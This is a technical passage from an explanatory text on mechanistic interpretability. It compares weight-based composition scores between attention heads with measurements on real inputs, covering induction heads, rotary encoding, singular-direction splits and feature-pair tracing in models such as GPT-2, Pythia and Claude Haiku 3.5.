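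None of these clamps isolates K-composition, because Singh and colleagues group the step in which the later head learns to read the earlier head's output with the step in which it matches tokens. In an experiment that comes closer, they gave a new model a fixed first layer from a fully trained one, so that only the second layer had to learn. The new model learned much faster when both models had started from the same random weights than when they had started from different ones. This is causal evidence that the alignment between the layers affects when induction appears. However, the label embeddings came with the fixed first layer, so some of the delay may have been in copying.

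### Composition scores compared with ablations

Singh and colleagues also checked composition scores against ablations, in which they switched off heads in the trained model. This check compares the scores with the ablation results pair by pair, though ablation is a different test from path patching.

Removing all three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85% when the second layer's attention was held fixed, but reduced it to 69.87% when its values were held fixed and its attention could change. This confirmed that these heads influence the second layer mainly through attention. Removing the other five first-layer heads showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy at 34.27% when attention was fixed and 99.32% when values were fixed. This model therefore relies on V-composition much more than the one in the 2021 paper did.

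To find individual links, Singh and colleagues left one head active in each layer and kept the second layer's values fixed. Six pairs clearly beat guessing between the two labels, and the best reached 90% accuracy. Each of the three previous-token heads was in at least one of these pairs. The composition scores also picked out the best pair and the link from the same previous-token head to the second-strongest induction head. Overall, though, the researchers found the scores much noisier than the ablations and harder to interpret.

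Singh and colleagues' comparison probably makes composition scores look somewhat worse than they would in a larger model. They used the simplified score, which omits the query and value weights, and their model's residual stream had only 64 dimensions. If each of the eight heads per layer used eight dimensions equally, the squared scores of unrelated pairs would vary by about 15% of their mean, compared with 2% for heads that use 64 of 768 dimensions equally. They compared the results by eye and did not calculate a correlation, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

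## What do measurements on real inputs add in larger models?

Running a model on text shows which connections between heads the model uses on that text and, in part, what information they carry. Researchers need these measurements in larger models because the composition score formula fits those models less well than it fits a two-layer model without MLPs. Researchers have also tried to improve the score by splitting each head into single directions, which made some known connections much clearer, but not the one from a previous-token head to an induction head.

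### Where the two-layer formula breaks down

The composition score multiplies two heads' matrices directly, so it misses any signal that an MLP changes between them. Rotary encoding, shared key weights and heads that perform several functions cause further problems.

Rotary encoding makes the effective QK matrix depend on distance. For two positions $n$ tokens apart, it is

$$W_Q^T\, R_n\, W_K$$

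where $R_n$ rotates pairs of the head's dimensions by angles proportional to $n$. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, conclude that they cannot calculate Q- and K-composition scores for models of this kind. One could calculate a separate score for each distance, but there is no longer a single score for a pair of heads. V-composition scores are unaffected, because rotary encoding leaves the OV matrix alone.

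Even a separate score for each distance could miss a change in behaviour. If the query weights use all the head's dimensions with equal strength, $R_n$ leaves the norm unchanged at every distance, as rotating the query did in the five-word example, but the amount a match adds to the attention score can still change. Suppose the match depends on a pair of dimensions that turns by 1 radian per token and would add 5 to the score at distance zero. Three tokens away it adds 5 cos 3, or about −4.95, which reduces attention to the match. With a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token, the match still adds about 4.98 after 100 tokens. An induction head that works over long distances therefore needs slowly turning pairs, and the composition score does not show whether it uses them.

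Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, recover a single QK matrix per head by applying the rotation to the residual vectors first. This simplifies the analysis of a given text, where every position is known. It doesn't restore a single composition score, because the earlier head's output must then be rotated according to its position.

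To avoid the problem of rotary encoding, Merullo and colleagues suggest comparing the earlier head's output with the key weights alone, though they did not try it. The projection kernel makes a comparison of this kind, but it cannot distinguish heads that share key weights, so this method does poorly in models such as Qwen2.

Any single score is hard to interpret for a head with several functions. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The head also joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three functions form separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs. A link that serves one of them may use only a few of the head's directions, but a composition score divides by the norm of the whole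 matrix, so it may understate that link.

### Splitting a head into single directions

Merullo and colleagues addressed this by scoring each direction separately. The earlier head's OV matrix is a sum of 64 parts, $A_j = \sigma_j\, u_j r_j^T$, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. The score of one part is

$$C(B, A_j) = \frac{\|B\,u_j\|}{\|B\|}$$

Because the directions $r_j$ are perpendicular, the original score is an average of these:

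$$C(B,A)^2 = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2\; C(B,A_j)^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This average can hide a single strong link. Two heads that share just one of 64 equally strong directions have a whole-matrix score below the typical chance level. Splitting the earlier head into its directions gives the shared one a score of 0.125 and the other 63 a score of 0. Doing this for all 9,504 pairs in the smallest GPT-2 model produces 608,256 scores per type of composition. Having more scores raises the highest one expected by chance, but for heads like these it would still be only about 0.05.

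Merullo and colleagues tested composition scores on links between heads already known from the name task in GPT-2. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads when the scores used whole matrices. The links were clearer when the scores used single directions. One part of L8H6, the head that suppresses the repeated name, scored five standard deviations above the average part in its link to the queries of L9H9, the head that outputs the correct name. Two parts of the duplicate-token head L3H0 stood out similarly in their links to the values of the suppressing heads.

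To check whether the model uses these directions, they then measured how much more attention L9H9 gives to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring part from a suppressing head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though removing it from L7H3 had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring part of each suppressing head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the part with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. A head's strongest direction therefore doesn't necessarily carry the signal, although the ordinary composition score gives it the most weight.

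The method did not work for K-composition. Merullo and colleagues tested the link from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5, and no direction stood out. This does not mean that there is no link, because path patching had already shown that L4H11 affects the keys of GPT-2's induction heads.

This is probably because the two signals differ in complexity. A suppressing head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, and changing the strength of one direction was enough to switch L9H9 from one name to the other. An induction head has to tell thousands of tokens apart, so it probably needs many directions. If so, a measure that counts shared directions, such as the projection kernel, suits this link better than a search for a single strong direction.

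### Different sentences use different directions

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the later head instead, and did so on actual text. If a QK matrix has query directions $p_k$, key directions $v_k$ and singular values $\tau_k$, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is a sum of 64 terms:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \tau_k\,(p_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

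The selection rule removes all the negative terms, along with as many of the smallest positive terms as these cancel out. The remaining terms add up to roughly the whole score. On 256 sentences from the name task, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often two or three. The number was also small on ordinary text. Some of this sparsity comes from the rule itself, since cancelling terms always shortens the list.

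The number of directions each head uses fits its function. L3H0 uses many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens, while L4H11 mainly uses one when it attends to the previous token. That direction determines where L4H11 attends but not what it writes, so the head can still send an induction head a signal with many dimensions.

Franco and Crovella used these directions to trace which earlier heads influence L9H9 and L10H0, another head that outputs names. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute, and the known links did not stand out. When they kept only the directions in use, L8H6 stood out. They contrast this with the composition score, which is the same for every input and so cannot be used to pick out the directions that matter for a particular sentence.

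Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for several functions within one head. They trained a mask that kept or suppressed each singular direction of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices while trying to preserve the model's output. On the name task, the mask kept about 9% of the directions, and the output matched the original 77% of the time. On a task that requires answering with a larger number, it kept about 5%, but the output matched only 33% of the time.

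In head L9H6, one important direction separates names from actions, and another highlights names, especially when they first appear. The strongest direction mainly picks out the first token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues did not measure links between heads, but their result suggests another reason for low composition scores. A direction that marks the start of a text can make up much of a matrix's norm without contributing to the link a researcher is looking for.

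One link can also carry different information in different sentences. Franco and colleagues looked for single directions in earlier outputs whose removal would make a head stop attending to a given token. They recalculated the softmax after each removal to account for competition between positions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L8H6 writes a matching signal at "to". L9H9 then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this mark would point to the wrong person, and L9H9 instead responds to more general cues about sentence structure.

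The composition score between L8H6 and L9H9 is the same for both kinds of sentence. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the traces. In a statistical test, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 were better than chance, but only 31% of those for the larger Gemma-2 2B were. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal that a head reads.

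### Tracing an induction head's key backwards

Chen and colleagues continue through MLPs by holding each neuron's activation at the value it had on the text. Their method also separates an attention head's key, query and value, so it can show what an induction head's key depends on. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", an induction head attends from the second "Bob" to "went". With invented numbers, the trace works as follows:

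1. Run the model once and save the attention weights and the output of every component.
2. Give the induction head one unit of credit at the second "Bob". Divide it among the attended positions according to how much each contributed to the output. Suppose "went" receives 0.9.
3. Split this equally between the key, the query and the value, so that each receives 0.3.
4. Divide the key's 0.3 among the components that wrote to the residual stream at "went", in proportion to their contributions to the attention score. If the score is 10 and the previous-token head contributed 6, that head receives 0.18.
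5. Repeat from the previous-token head, which attended from "went" to the first "Bob", and continue until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Step 4 computes the K-composition term, $x_i^T W_{QK}\, o^h_j$, with the actual vectors from the sentence. Unlike a composition score, this term reflects what the earlier head attended to and whether its output matched the query.

On 100 sentences, previous-token heads ranked near the top for the induction heads' keys, as path patching had suggested. Duplicate-token heads always appeared in the ranking for the induction heads' queries, with a median rank of 1, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched those queries. These results are compatible because a component can contribute to a query even if the model's output doesn't depend on that contribution. The method also assigns equal credit to the key and the query in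 advance, so it cannot show which matters more.

When Chen and colleagues added first-layer heads to the rankings, the typical rank of the previous-token heads in the keys fell from third to seventh. Across all three branches, L4H11 received 2.9% of the credit on the name task and 0.5% on control sentences with no repeated name. The first-layer head L0H1 received 13.1% on the name task and 10.3% on the control sentences. Step 4 may partly explain this, because a component gets credit even if it adds the same amount to the score at every position, which doesn't change the softmax output.

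Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when measuring individual links by using the standard deviation of $x_i^T W_{QK}\, o^h_j$ across positions $j$, so a contribution that is the same at every position scores zero. They tested the measure in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they added up its scores with all later attention heads, then removed its output from the input to those heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

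Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage was between 0.72 and 0.86. This is much better evidence than exists for composition scores in models of this size. But the components were deliberately chosen to have a wide range of scores, which probably raised the correlation. The test also concerns each component's total influence on later attention, so it does not show that the scores rank individual pairs of heads correctly.

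### Explaining an attention score with pairs of features

The trace identifies the component that contributed to a key but not the information it supplied. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the information itself. They use sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate each residual vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction that usually has a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". If features $f$ and $g$ have strengths $a_f$ and $b_g$ at the two positions, the attention score is

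$$\sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\; f^T W_{QK}\, g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term is one feature pair's contribution to the attention score. The sum explains that score but not how positions compete for attention, which researchers still have to examine by hand.

Kamath and colleagues' induction example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". They first identified the heads that carry information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The feature pairs in these heads suggested that the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

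They then asked how the position of "Sally" came to encode that this was an aunt's name. A group of earlier heads had attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and written a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". These heads acted as previous-token heads, but the main feature pair behind their attention matched a first name with a title before a name. They might therefore not look like previous-token heads on random tokens, which contain few titles followed by names. However, Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, so the heads may also attend to the preceding token because of its position.

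The researchers tested the explanation by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys at "Sally", only for the heads they had identified. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". To get this effect, they had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. A single pair of heads is therefore a small part of induction in this model.

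One head can also match in several ways at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary". Features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other. In addition, the heads generally tend to attend to names, which resembles plain copying. The same heads can therefore combine induction with copying even on one sentence.

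### Matching on sound and meaning

Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in the same model often match identical tokens, while heads in the middle layers match more flexibly, which the researchers call fuzzy induction. The middle-layer heads match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. In the head that links "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the largest feature pair consists of a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

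Whether a two-head composition score could detect such a link depends on the order of the steps. Suppose an MLP works out the sound of "dream", and a head then copies the sound to the line break. The later head can read this output directly, so the two heads can have a high score. If instead a head copies the identity of "dream" to the line break and an MLP there works out the sound, the product of the two heads' matrices leaves out the MLP's step, which the match depends on. The score could then be at chance level even if the model depends on both heads.

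A high score would still not show what kind of match it was. Take two words, "hot" and "cold", with perpendicular embeddings, and consider the composed matrices for matching each word with itself and with its opposite:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix for matching identical tokens and the matrix for matching opposites have the same norm, so their composition scores can be identical. The first has eigenvalues 1 and 1, and the second has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The eigenvalue statistic is therefore 1 for literal matching and 0 for opposites, even though the second head matches opposites perfectly. Comparing features instead of tokens could solve this, but a researcher would first have to know which features to compare.

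K-composition on real text doesn't have to involve induction either. Luger and colleagues studied a head that tends to attend between places that do not belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and written features for Zambia at the "a". The later head's key read those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The two heads work in two steps, but this isn't induction because the later head responds to a mismatch.

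### Coverage of inputs

Weight-based scores do not depend on the choice of input, but they do not show how often the model uses a connection between heads. Measurements on real inputs show which connections the model uses on the chosen text, though the results may differ on other text.

A few examples can mislead about what a head does. One head joins the two tokens of a year, and feature pairs from individual examples suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

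Merullo and colleagues found the opposite problem in GPT-2, a strong link in the weights that had little effect on the name task. Among the heads before layer 9, L8H3 contained the single direction with the strongest link to L9H9's attention, although earlier studies of the task had not identified this head. Removing that direction hardly affected L9H9's preference between names. The researchers had to run the model on other text to form an idea of L8H3's purpose. After a verb such as "reading", L8H3 gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable earlier noun, such as "book", and about 5% to an unsuitable one. Strengthening its signal raised L9H9's attention to the same tokens from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied between examples.
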